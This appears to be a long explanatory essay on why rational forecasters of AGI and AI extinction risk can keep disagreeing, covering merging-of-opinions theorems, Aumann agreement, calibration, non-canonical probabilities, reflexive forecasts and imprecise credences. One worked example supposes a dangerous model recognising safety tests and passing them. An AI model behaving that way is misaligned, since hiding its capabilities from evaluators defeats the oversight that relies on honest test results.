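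The influence of two forecasters' priors fades with evidence only if neither prior rules out the truth. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair will still say 50% after a million tosses with 300,000 heads. The forecasters must also regard the tosses as exchangeable. De Finetti treated exchangeability as an assumption people may or may not make about a given series, and *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) explains that he did not think rationality required it.

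Some questions about AI fit the assumption quite well. If a tester draws tasks at random from a fixed set and gives them to a fixed model, the order of successes and failures should carry no information, and any two open-minded forecasters will soon agree on the model's success rate. But the assumption fits years of AI research badly, because a forecaster who expects growing computing power to make AGI more likely in later years thinks the order of the years matters.

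### A yes-or-no hypothesis

"AGI will arrive by the end of 2030" is a single claim, with no long-run proportion to discover. To update on evidence about such a claim, a Bayesian uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If Anna and Ben agree about the likelihood ratio, they add the same amount to their log-odds, and the distance between them on that scale never changes. Suppose Anna starts at 0.1%, which is odds of 1 to 999, and Ben at 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3. His odds are 333 times hers, and they will still be 333 times hers after any amount of shared evidence. In percentages, though, the gap can do almost anything:

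| Likelihood ratio of all the evidence so far | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 25% |
| 55 | 5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.9997% |

Evidence of 1,000 to 1 is extremely strong, yet it leaves the two forecasters further apart in percentage points than they were at the start. Neither has made a mistake, and they agree completely about how strong the evidence is. Their percentages come close together only near 0% or 100%, where even a large difference in odds is a fraction of a percentage point.

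The same arithmetic applies to the coin, but with far more evidence. A run of 300 heads in 1,000 tosses favours "this coin lands heads 30% of the time" over "this coin is fair" by more than 10³⁵ to 1, which is far more than enough to outweigh an initial disagreement of 333 to 1. Whether two people will agree about AGI therefore depends on how much evidence arrives before they have to act, compared with how far apart they began.

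### Merging of opinions

The best-known general result is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). It concerns two people who assign a probability to every possible event and watch the same stream of evidence. The theorem measures their disagreement by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between their probabilities for any one event. A distance of 0 means that they agree about everything, and a distance of 1 means that one of them is sure something will happen and the other is sure it won't.

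Suppose Ben never gives probability zero to anything that Anna thinks possible. Mathematicians then say that Anna's probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's. Blackwell and Dubins proved that Anna must then be certain that the distance between their probabilities will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds the other way round, Ben must be certain of it too.

A special case shows why. Suppose Anna has a theory that assigns a probability to every future result in AI, and Ben gives her theory a credence of 1% and spreads the other 99% over its rivals. Whatever sequence of results occurs, the probability Anna gave it can be at most 100 times the probability Ben gave it, because his 1% credence in her theory contributes a hundredth of her probability to his. But if their forecasts went on differing forever, Anna would expect that ratio to grow without limit. She must therefore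 conclude that the differences will shrink towards zero.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how quickly forecasters come to agree. On a question where Anna says 50% and Ben says 10%, her lead is multiplied by 5 if the event happens and by 5/9 if it doesn't. By her own probabilities, her lead grows by an average factor of 5/3 per question (the geometric mean), so nine such questions would take it to about 100. She should therefore expect no more than about nine disagreements of that size before Ben comes to agree with her. Merging need not take long when there are many questions and the answers come quickly.

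Absolute continuity is close to indispensable for merging. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that merging essentially fails without it. But Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality does not require it. When there are uncountably many possibilities, such as the exact moment at which something will happen, every forecaster has to give most of them probability zero, and two forecasters may choose different ones. Forecasters can satisfy the condition even when their probabilities for an event are as far apart as 1% and 99%, but they violate it if one gives the event 0.0001% and the other gives it exactly zero.

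*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the Bayesian reading of the theorem concerns one forecaster's beliefs, in this case Anna's, and that those beliefs may be wrong. If events follow a course to which she gave probability zero, the theorem does not determine whether she and Ben will ever agree.

AI forecasters probably meet the condition on zeros for the questions people usually ask them, since few would give exactly 0% to AGI by 2030. They share much of their evidence, though staff at AI companies see results that outsiders don't. The requirement that the evidence eventually answer every question at issue is harder to meet. Anna and Ben might eventually give identical forecasts for next year's test scores but still disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe in 2040, because their different views about the catastrophe imply the same test scores. Under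 the theorem, they can keep disagreeing until they get evidence that bears on the catastrophe itself.

### Evidence that drives people apart

So far Anna and Ben have assigned the same likelihood ratio to each piece of evidence. If their ratios differ, the same evidence can push them in opposite directions. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues showed the same mixed set of studies on capital punishment to its supporters and opponents, and both groups became more confident in their existing view. Psychologists have often treated this as plainly irrational, but Nielsen and Stewart prove that two coherent people will move apart on a claim exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the one with the lower credence and above 1 for the one with the higher.

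Two forecasters can both obey Bayes' rule and still move further apart after reading the same report about AI. Suppose a company reports that its new model passed every safety test. Anna thinks a safe model would pass with 80% probability and a dangerous one with 20%, so the report divides her odds of danger by four. If she started at 20%, she drops to about 6%. Ben thinks a dangerous model would be capable enough to recognise the tests and would pass with 90% probability, while a safe but less capable one would pass with 60%. The report multiplies his odds of danger by 1.5, so if he started at 40%, he rises to 50%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to about 44.

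People can even agree completely about a claim and then disagree after seeing the same evidence. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, one person gives some claim G a 10% probability, another gives it 90%, and both expect a fair coin to land heads with 50% probability whether or not G is true. G and the coin "match" if G is true and the coin lands heads, or if G is false and it lands tails. Both people give a match a 50% probability. Then the coin lands heads, so a match now requires G to be true, and their probabilities for a match become 10% and 90% because they already disagreed about G.

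Nielsen and Stewart also ask what happens if the evidence goes on forever and absolute continuity fails only in part. Anna's probabilities then consist of a share δ that is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's and a remaining share that he rules out entirely. Anna must give probability δ to merging with Ben and probability 1 − δ to the distance between them growing to its maximum of 1, so she can't coherently expect them to settle at a moderate disagreement. To see why, imagine that a weighted coin decides which part of Anna's beliefs is correct. If it is the part Ben allows for, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. Otherwise, Anna becomes ever surer of something to which Ben has assigned probability zero, which no evidence can raise.

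The law is less worrying for most practical forecasts than it sounds. Suppose Anna is 30% confident that a coin is exactly fair, while Ben spreads his credence smoothly over all possible biases and so gives "exactly fair" a probability of zero. If the proportion of heads approaches one half, Anna will become nearly certain that the coin is exactly fair and Ben will remain certain that it isn't, which puts them at the maximum distance. Yet both will give almost exactly 50% for heads on the next toss. They disagree about an infinite series of tosses, and no finite number of tosses could settle it. A question with a deadline can be settled in finite time, so the more relevant warning for AI is that coherent forecasters can move further apart after reading the same safety report.

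### Doubt about what the signals mean

Economists often assume that everyone has the same prior, and justify this by saying that people with a long common experience would have learned to agree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) dispute that justification in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. In their model, two people watch an endless stream of public signals about whether a claim is true. In the standard version, both know how reliable the signals are. If 70% of signals are positive when the claim is true and 30% when it is false, then 70 positive signals in a hundred favour the claim by more than 10¹⁴ to 1, and the two end up agreeing.

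Acemoglu and colleagues then add a very small doubt about whether the signals are reliable. In their example, with invented numbers, Anna is almost certain that if the claim is true, the long-run share of positive signals will be within half a percentage point of 70%. Ben is almost certain that it will be within half a percentage point of 72%. Each also sees a one-in-a-million chance that the signals are meaningless, in which case any share could occur whether or not the claim is true. If the share settles at 70%, Anna becomes practically certain that the claim is true. Ben believes meaningful signals would not have produced that share, so he concludes that the signals are meaningless and returns to his prior.

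If their priors were 1/3 and 2/3, they finish at least 1/3 apart whatever share they observe. Each was also nearly certain beforehand of learning the truth, and nearly certain that the other would not. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every standard model, however reliable the signals, some vanishingly small doubt has this kind of effect. Only some kinds of doubt do this. In their main example, agreement fails when the distributions describing the doubt have thick tails, so that large surprises remain fairly credible, and holds when the tails are thin, as in a normal distribution.

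More positive signals can sometimes make somebody less confident. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but residue at every site in the country would suggest that the detectors were faulty.

This model does not contradict Blackwell and Dubins, because Anna and Ben agree about the future signals and disagree only about what produces them. Forecasters can disagree in the same way about AI benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems that developers use to compare models. They may extrapolate the same trend in scores but disagree about whether high scores mean that AGI is near or that the tests measure something narrower.

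The breakdown may also take a long time. Distinguishing a 70% share from a 72% share takes thousands of signals, and after only a few hundred, Anna and Ben would both be confident that the claim was true. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the doubt is small enough, the two nearly agree for a long middle period. AI forecasters can't count on such a period, because they start with large doubts about what the evidence means.

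### Common priors and common knowledge

Robert Aumann, in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), considered two people who have the same prior but different evidence. He proved that if their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because Anna and Ben must know each other's probabilities, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

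The proof is as follows. If Anna's posterior, *q*₁, and Ben's posterior, *q*₂, are common knowledge, then both people know that the truth lies in a set of possibilities throughout which Anna's posterior would be *q*₁ and Ben's would be *q*₂. Anna's information divides this set into cells. The event has probability *q*₁ in every cell, so it has probability *q*₁ in the set as a whole. Ben's information divides the set differently, but by the same argument the event has probability *q*₂ in the set as a whole. Since Anna and Ben share a prior, the event has only one probability in the set, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

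Aumann's four-state example, retold here with cards, shows that two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. A dealer draws a card numbered from 1 to 4, and Anna and Ben each estimate the probability that it is either a 1 or a 4. Anna learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Anna learns that it is low and says 1/2, while Ben learns that it isn't the 4 and says 1/3. Their answers differ even though each could have worked out the other's in advance.

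Anna and Ben can reach agreement by continuing to announce their probabilities. Everyone can infer from Ben's 1/3 that the card isn't the 4. Anna knew that already, so she says 1/2 again. If the card had been the 3, she would now have known it and said 0. Ben can therefore rule out the 3 as well, and he moves to 1/2. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that such exchanges always end in agreement after finitely many rounds if the number of possibilities is finite. Scott Aaronson later showed that people with a common prior will probably get to within ε of each other after exchanging a number of bits proportional to 1/ε², however much each of them knows.

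Forecasters may agree on a poor forecast. Suppose Anna sees the result of one fair coin toss, Ben sees the result of another, and the question is whether the results match. Each says 50%, and neither learns anything from the other's answer, so they both stay at 50%. If they told each other what they saw, they would know the answer.

Agreement can also take extra rounds because, as Halpern objected, a single number doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and make some private tosses. Someone who has seen one head will give 2/3 as the probability of heads, and so will someone who has seen three heads and a tail. A listener who hears only "2/3" has to keep talking to find out which tosses the speaker saw.

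Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, conclude from the theorem that such people cannot honestly disagree, because another person's opinion summarises everything that person knows. AI forecasters publish their probabilities and read each other's, yet many have disagreed for years. At least one of Aumann's conditions must therefore fail for them, and the common prior is the obvious candidate. John Harsanyi argued that rational people who have always had the same information would have the same probabilities, which is close to the uniqueness that White defended. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other disagree strongly. But he added that they may suspect each other of systematic biases in reasoning, in which case their disagreement would not show that their priors differ.

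### Calibration as a test

Philip Dawid asked what happens when outcomes, and not only other people, get to judge a forecaster. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), imagines somebody who forecasts rain every day and learns each result before making the next forecast. A critic picks out some of the days by any rule that decides whether to include a day before its weather is known, such as "Mondays", "days after rain" or "days when the forecast was about 30%". Let *p*ₖ be the proportion of the selected days up to day *k* on which it rained, and πₖ the average forecast for those days. Dawid proved that if the rule selects endlessly many days, a coherent forecaster must be certain that

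*p*ₖ − πₖ → 0.

By the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's error has an expected value of zero, so the errors cancel in a long average. This holds even if the average includes only some of the days, as long as they are picked in advance.

Dawid found this troubling because real forecasters often turn out to be miscalibrated, and sensible ones admit that they might be, but a coherent forecaster has to give that possibility a probability of zero. Someone who notices that it rains on only 20% of their "30%" days, and starts saying 20% instead, is abandoning their original probabilities. Dawid wondered whether a prior could be designed to stay calibrated whatever happened, but Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. For any forecaster, there is a possible climate in which the probability of rain each day differs from what that forecaster says.

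The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that the problem was assuming a forecaster could have such a prior, since they would need to decide in advance how to respond to every future discovery, which nobody can do. He also thought Dawid had left it vague when a forecaster should start to worry, because no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about the infinite long run.

*Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) considers forecasting systems that a computer could run, and tests them on every selection of days that a computer could make. To pass a test for rain forecasts, a system's average forecast on the selected days must match the proportion of them that are rainy in the long run. Any two systems that pass all these tests must eventually agree. Suppose that Anna's forecast was at least ten percentage points higher than Ben's on infinitely many days. A computer could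 select exactly those days. Their average forecasts on those days would differ by at least ten points, so they could not both match the proportion of rainy days, and at least one of them would fail the test.

In the town with two weather services, the one that always forecasts 30% would fail a test on the days when its rival forecasts 90%. Dawid explains in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) that he limited the tests to computable ones to keep their number countable. If a forecaster passes each of countably many tests with probability 1, it also passes all of them together with probability 1, which isn't true in general of uncountable collections.

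This result doesn't require a common prior or an endless series of similar trials. Dawid calls the values on which the systems agree objective, but only relative to the information they use, so forecasters with satellite pictures will converge on different values from forecasters with a barometer. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), he added that the agreed values are typically not computable, and concluded that the idea of a risk belonging to an individual case remains deeply problematic, though often useful.

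The agreement also comes only in the limit, and two systems can differ widely on any finite set of cases. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, offer a version for finite data. They take two models that predict, for example, which patients will fall ill, and find a large group of patients for whom one model consistently gives a higher probability than the other. The group's actual rate of illness shows that at least one of the models is wrong. They correct that model on the group and repeat. Each correction makes a model measurably more accurate, so the process soon stops, and it can stop only when the models nearly agree about nearly everyone.

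Roth and colleagues stress that they can guarantee agreement but not truth. They also consider the objection of a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom the corrected models still differ. They answer that there are few enough people like Kasey for a panel of experts to examine each one separately. Forecasters can use this method to settle their differences over the hundreds of short-range questions they answer, but not over whether AGI will arrive by 2030, because that is a single case with no group to check it against.

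### One event with a deadline

By January 2031, people who share a definition of AGI and can see what has been built will agree about whether it arrived in time. Anyone making a decision in 2027 needs to know how far apart reasonable forecasters may still be before then, and none of the theorems limits that gap. A rough limit has to be calculated from the log-odds. If Anna starts at 0.1% and Ben at 25%, shared evidence of 33 to 1 against AGI is enough to bring them within a percentage point of each other, near zero. Evidence in favour would have to reach about 99,000 to 1 to bring them equally close near 100%. With any evidence between those two strengths, they remain more than a point apart.

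A deadline can also make forecasters look as if they are converging when they aren't. Suppose Ben's 25% forecast of AGI in the four years to the end of 2030 comes from a fixed chance of about 7% a year, and Anna's 0.1% from 0.025% a year. If three years pass without AGI and neither changes their mind about the yearly chance, Ben's forecast for the remaining year is 7% and Anna's is 0.025%. The gap has shrunk from about 25 percentage points to about 7. If they are then asked about the four years to the end of 2033, they will say 25% and 0.1% again.

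## Whether the evidence fixes one number for an unprecedented outcome

By 2031 Anna and Ben, the forecasters from the previous section, will know whether AGI arrived in time. Human extinction is harder to forecast, because nothing like it has happened before and nobody would be left to record the result. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of its probability are too poorly founded to guide governments. They published the argument again in October 2026, when p(doom) had become a matter of public debate.

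### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right: pointing to past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Past cases give very good probability estimates for coin tosses and good enough ones for car insurance, where the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%. Choosing the cases is harder in geopolitics. In Tetlock's example, a forecaster wondering in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on whether anyone will build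 superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

They concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", since even a car insurer has to choose one by intuition. Their objection therefore depends on how much the probability of extinction varies with that choice. A government could still use the estimate if sensible choices changed it by a factor of two, but they think the variation is orders of magnitude.

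A good theory can supply a probability without past cases. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes gives himself a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel. Similarly, astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, while data from nuclear tests help physicists estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some models assume that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is much less well supported than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AGI.

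The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's judgement. A good record may justify trusting a forecaster who gives no reasons, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record on other questions counts for much when the outcome is unprecedented. For example, few people would prepare for aliens to land within a year because someone who was excellent at predicting elections said, without evidence, that they would.

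Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small probabilities. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability of an event, while forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of F getting the better Brier score. With a logarithmic scoring rule, which grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million.

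The test needs far fewer questions if F and G answer the same ones, because luck then affects both scores alike. About 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if they all concerned events with a true probability below 1%. In that last case, G would have said 1% a thousand times, but only about five of the events would have happened. An examiner can therefore catch a forecaster who exaggerates everyday small risks. A forecaster who passes this test may not be reliable about extinction, though, because the objection about elections and aliens still applies.

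Their conclusion is about government, and they don't object to companies or academics making such forecasts. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A law against releasing AI models for anyone to download would burden many people, who could fairly ask where the 10% came from. In a preface to the 2026 version, they add that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and that Narayanan advises a panel of experts who forecast AI progress.

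### Replies in defence of numbers

A staff member at Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which leaves open how much. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to such phrases, their answers varied widely. Numbers can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

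The Metaculus reply illustrates the benefits of numbers with two people who learn of a hugely disruptive cyberattack carried out with AI. The first had given such an attack a 1% chance and extinction from AI a one-in-a-million chance, and now raises the extinction risk to one in a thousand. The second had given the attack an 80% chance and raises the extinction risk only from 10% to 10.2%. The first person's figures are inconsistent. If there was a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand, the risk was already at least one in 100,000, ten times what they said. But this error supports the case for numbers, since nobody could have found it if the person had said "very unlikely" throughout.

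Forecasters have also done well on events with few close precedents. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published a piece titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is a single success that a defender of such forecasts picked afterwards, and wars are less unusual than extinction, but the example shows that a probability can be informative even when no one has a formula for calculating it.

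Katja Grace, who has led several large surveys of AI researchers, asks on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet how society makes other subjective probabilities usable. A particular company can't go bankrupt repeatedly to give us a frequency, and even a patient with a common disease is never exactly the average patient. Yet investors' guesses about a company's bankruptcy affect its share price, and people take that price seriously. One of her readers objected that traders have money at stake, unlike most researchers who state a p(doom). Lenders also see many companies fail each year and can learn whose guesses to trust. Financial markets might therefore help to price AI accidents that an insurer could pay for, but not extinction, since nobody would be left to collect a payout.

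### Rival frameworks that fit the same facts

Narayanan and Kapoor blame the forecasters' methods. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, argues that even perfect Bayesians with unlimited computing power wouldn't arrive at one number. The post calls a probability canonical if it is stable across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence.

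The chance that a known asteroid will hit Earth is canonical in this sense. Its path follows from laws that every astronomer accepts, and each new sighting narrows the range of possible paths. In February 2025 NASA's estimate of the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would strike in 2032 peaked at 3.1%, and the European Space Agency's at 2.8%. Within days, further observations brought both estimates close to zero, so the agencies came to agree without anyone observing a collision. Estimates for undiscovered asteroids are less secure, since Salotti's figure and Ord's differ by a factor of 300.

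The post contrasts two ways of thinking about superintelligent AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die if nothing changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, mocked this with a parable about a cult that hopes an approaching asteroid will bring immortality. The post uses the two men as illustrations and doesn't claim to represent their full views. Bostrom's paper, for instance, considers every p(doom) from 1% to 99%.

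Suppose that extinction has a probability of 50% under a high-risk framework and 1% under a low-risk one. Anna has 80% credence in the high-risk framework and Ben has 10%. Averaging over the two frameworks, Anna gives extinction 40% and Ben gives it 6%. New models, investments and laws appear every year, but if both frameworks led people to expect these developments about equally, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. Even if ten years of news favours the high-risk framework by 1.1 to 1, Anna only moves to 41% and Ben is still at 6% after rounding, so their forecasts still depend mainly on their priors.

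The econometrician Charles Manski studied this general problem under the name partial identification. Suppose 80% of the people in a pollster's sample answer, and 60% of those say yes. If the pollster knows nothing about the rest, the true share of yes could be anywhere from 48%, if they would all have said no, to 68%, if they would all have said yes. Polling a million more people in the same way would make the estimates of these two limits more precise but would not bring the limits closer together. A quantity is point-identified if enough data of the same kind would narrow it to one value, and partially identified if even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range. In the example of Anna and Ben, the range runs from 1% to 50%.

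### Universal priors

The disagreement would go away if there were one correct prior. Ray Solomonoff proposed a candidate in the 1960s. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that generates predictions, and gave a hypothesis whose shortest program is *K* bits long a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. People call this prior universal because it includes every hypothesis that a computer could represent.

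But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Sorting a list may take one word in a language with a built-in command for it and a page in another. Mathematicians have proved that changing the language can lengthen the shortest programs by no more than a fixed amount, because one can always add a translator from the old language to the new, but the translator may be long. Suppose that the high-risk framework is ten bits shorter than the low-risk one in Anna's language and ten bits longer in Ben's. Anna then starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the high-risk framework, and Ben with odds of about 1,000 to 1 against it. Ben would need evidence favouring it by about a million to one to reach Anna's starting odds.

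The choice of language hardly matters for the bent coin, since 1,000 tosses can give evidence of 10³⁵ to 1, but it always matters if the likelihood ratio stays near 1.

One objection is that a good Bayesian averages over many hypotheses, so the moderate ones should keep the total steady. If half of everyone's credence stays on hypotheses that give extinction a 10% chance, while the other half moves between 50% and 1%, the overall probability moves only between 30% and 5.5%. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* replies that a change of framework can turn whole clusters of hypotheses from simple to complex, including the moderate ones. That is possible, but nobody has written either framework as a program, so nobody knows whether translating between them would take two bits or two thousand. The theorem about translators also gives only an upper limit on how much the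 two languages can disagree, so they may agree almost perfectly about which framework is simpler.

### Does ordinary evidence discriminate?

A reader replied in the comments that unprecedented events aren't always hard to forecast. People on a planet that no meteor had ever hit could still use physics to work out what would happen if they saw an object the size of the Moon approaching. The reader thinks AI is similar in principle, because there is already plenty of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics. People who argue about AI extinction base their views on models of how these things work, and their opponents challenge those models with other facts.

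The post's author answered that the amount of evidence doesn't matter unless the evidence favours one framework over the other. Everyone agrees on how gravity moves a meteor, but people dispute the mechanism by which AI would or wouldn't cause a catastrophe. Two frameworks can incorporate the same facts about algorithms and economics and still differ in the one component that concerns the catastrophe.

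This answer overstates how easily both frameworks can fit the facts. A likelihood ratio compares how probable each framework made the evidence before it came in, so adjusting a framework afterwards doesn't change the ratio. If the high-risk framework gave a development a 5% chance, the low-risk framework gave it 50%, and it then happened, the evidence favours the low-risk framework by ten to one. The answer is more convincing when the adjustment changes only, say, the expected speed of progress and not the claim about catastrophe. How much ordinary evidence has favoured either side is therefore an empirical question that would have to be investigated claim by claim.

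According to the post, even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't make the frameworks agree, but this can't be true of every version of them. A framework that gives extinction a 10% chance in each decade implies a chance of about 1 in 38,000 of surviving a thousand years, so people who survived that long could safely reject it. A framework avoids this problem only if it ties the danger to something that hasn't happened yet, such as building a superintelligence.

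Some evidence may even increase the disagreement between the frameworks, like the safety report that Anna and Ben read in opposite ways. In the post's example, a new model finds large numbers of unknown security flaws in software. Someone with the high-risk view takes this as a sign that capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them, while someone with the low-risk view takes it as a warning that will prompt regulators to act in time.

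Some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can establish that a loss is permanent, since humanity might recover later, so any test with an end date will misjudge some futures. This is a problem for forecasts about permanent loss, but not for a forecast that everyone will be dead by 2036.

The post hasn't been peer reviewed. Its appendix contains several theorems that the author believes are new and a conjecture that the author tried and failed to prove. The theorem about p(doom) assumes that the likelihood ratio stays near 1, so even if the proof is correct, it shows only what would follow if AI evidence met that condition.

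In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND discuss the worry that AGI research may be what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigm field, one whose members lack shared standards for what counts as evidence. If so, more data may not settle its disputes until somebody finds a better way of framing them. They still think forecasts are useful in the meantime, partly because making them exposes hidden assumptions.

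### Forecasts that change what they forecast

AI companies, investors and governments respond to forecasts about AI, whereas an asteroid doesn't respond to astronomers' predictions. This effect is called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. Chip companies began to use it as a common schedule, and Gordon Moore said it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because everyone knew that a company that didn't keep to the schedule would fall behind.

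When a forecast can affect the outcome, which is called reflexivity, more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if investors expect it and fund the research, and a 30% chance if they don't. Suppose also that they expect it if and only if the leading published forecast is above 50%. A leading forecast of 80% would then be correct because investors would fund the research, and one of 30% would also be correct because they wouldn't. The evidence about the technology doesn't determine which of the two to publish.

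Governments' response to a forecast can also make it impossible to publish a correct one. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20% if governments do nothing and 4% if they act, and they act only if the published forecast is above 10%. Any forecast above 10% then lowers the risk to 4%, and any other forecast leaves it at 20%, so no published forecast can be correct. A correct forecast is possible if governments respond gradually. For example, if each percentage point in the forecast takes one point off the original 20%, publishing a forecast of 10% produces a risk of 10%.

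Low forecasts can mislead for the same reason. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. It would be a mistake to cite their optimism as evidence that no restrictions are needed.

The usual remedy is to state what the forecast assumes. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction system, recommends wording such as "if no action is taken, then ...". But a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that "no action" means anything definite for AI. With climate change, one can imagine a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI companies, however, try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making a good product, so a world in which capabilities grow and safety doesn't is unrealistic. Forecasters can avoid this problem by comparing outcomes with and without a definite policy,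 such as a particular licensing law. This would also be more useful to governments because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, decision-makers can't learn from a 20% forecast alone whether anything they do would change it.

The strength of such effects is hard to measure. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which discusses political betting markets, explains that the news that moves a market's probability also reaches voters, donors and journalists directly. To isolate the effect of the probability, researchers would need cases in which it moved for some unrelated reason.

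### Reporting a set of probabilities

If the evidence leaves a range of probabilities open, a forecaster who reports one number has to pick it by some convention, and listeners may not know which. Richard Ngo describes one in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Under these norms, someone asked whether humanity will ever cooperate with aliens might say 10%, 20% or 30%, but nothing close to zero, because they doubt it is even the right question. This resembles the insiders' use of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

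The forecaster could report the whole range instead. Hájek and Strasser suggested this to Davidson, proposing an imprecise credence from 5% to 30%. The formal version is a credal set. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), it replaces the single probability of an event with a lower and an upper one, and is most useful when data are scarce or conflicting. The set contains every weighted average of its members, so for a yes-or-no question it is an interval.

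A forecaster updates a credal set by applying Bayes' rule to each probability in it. If the set for some claim runs from 1% to 50%, evidence of 10 to 1 against the claim will move the range to 0.1% to 9%, and evidence of 10 to 1 in favour will move it to 9% to 91%. A forecaster who tries to assume nothing by starting with every probability strictly between 0 and 1 will still have all of them after any finite amount of evidence. For evidence to change the set, the forecaster therefore has to exclude some probabilities from the start, and two forecasters may exclude different ones.

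In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga objected that holding a range of credences can permit bad decisions. Suppose a forecaster's credence in AGI by 2036 runs from 5% to 30%. They are offered, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by then. They may decline, since the ticket could be worth only 5 cents. They are then offered 20 cents to issue an identical ticket, and they may decline that too, since it could cost them 30. Accepting both would have made them 10 cents whatever happened, because the payouts would have cancelled out. Anyone with an exact credence would have accepted at least one of the offers.

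Defenders reply that a forecaster who knows both offers are coming should judge them together, because every probability in the range favours accepting the pair. Someone who sees only one offer at a time may miss the 10 cents, but missing a profit is not as bad as the certain loss in a Dutch book. Using an exact credence to avoid the problem would mean inventing precision the evidence doesn't support.

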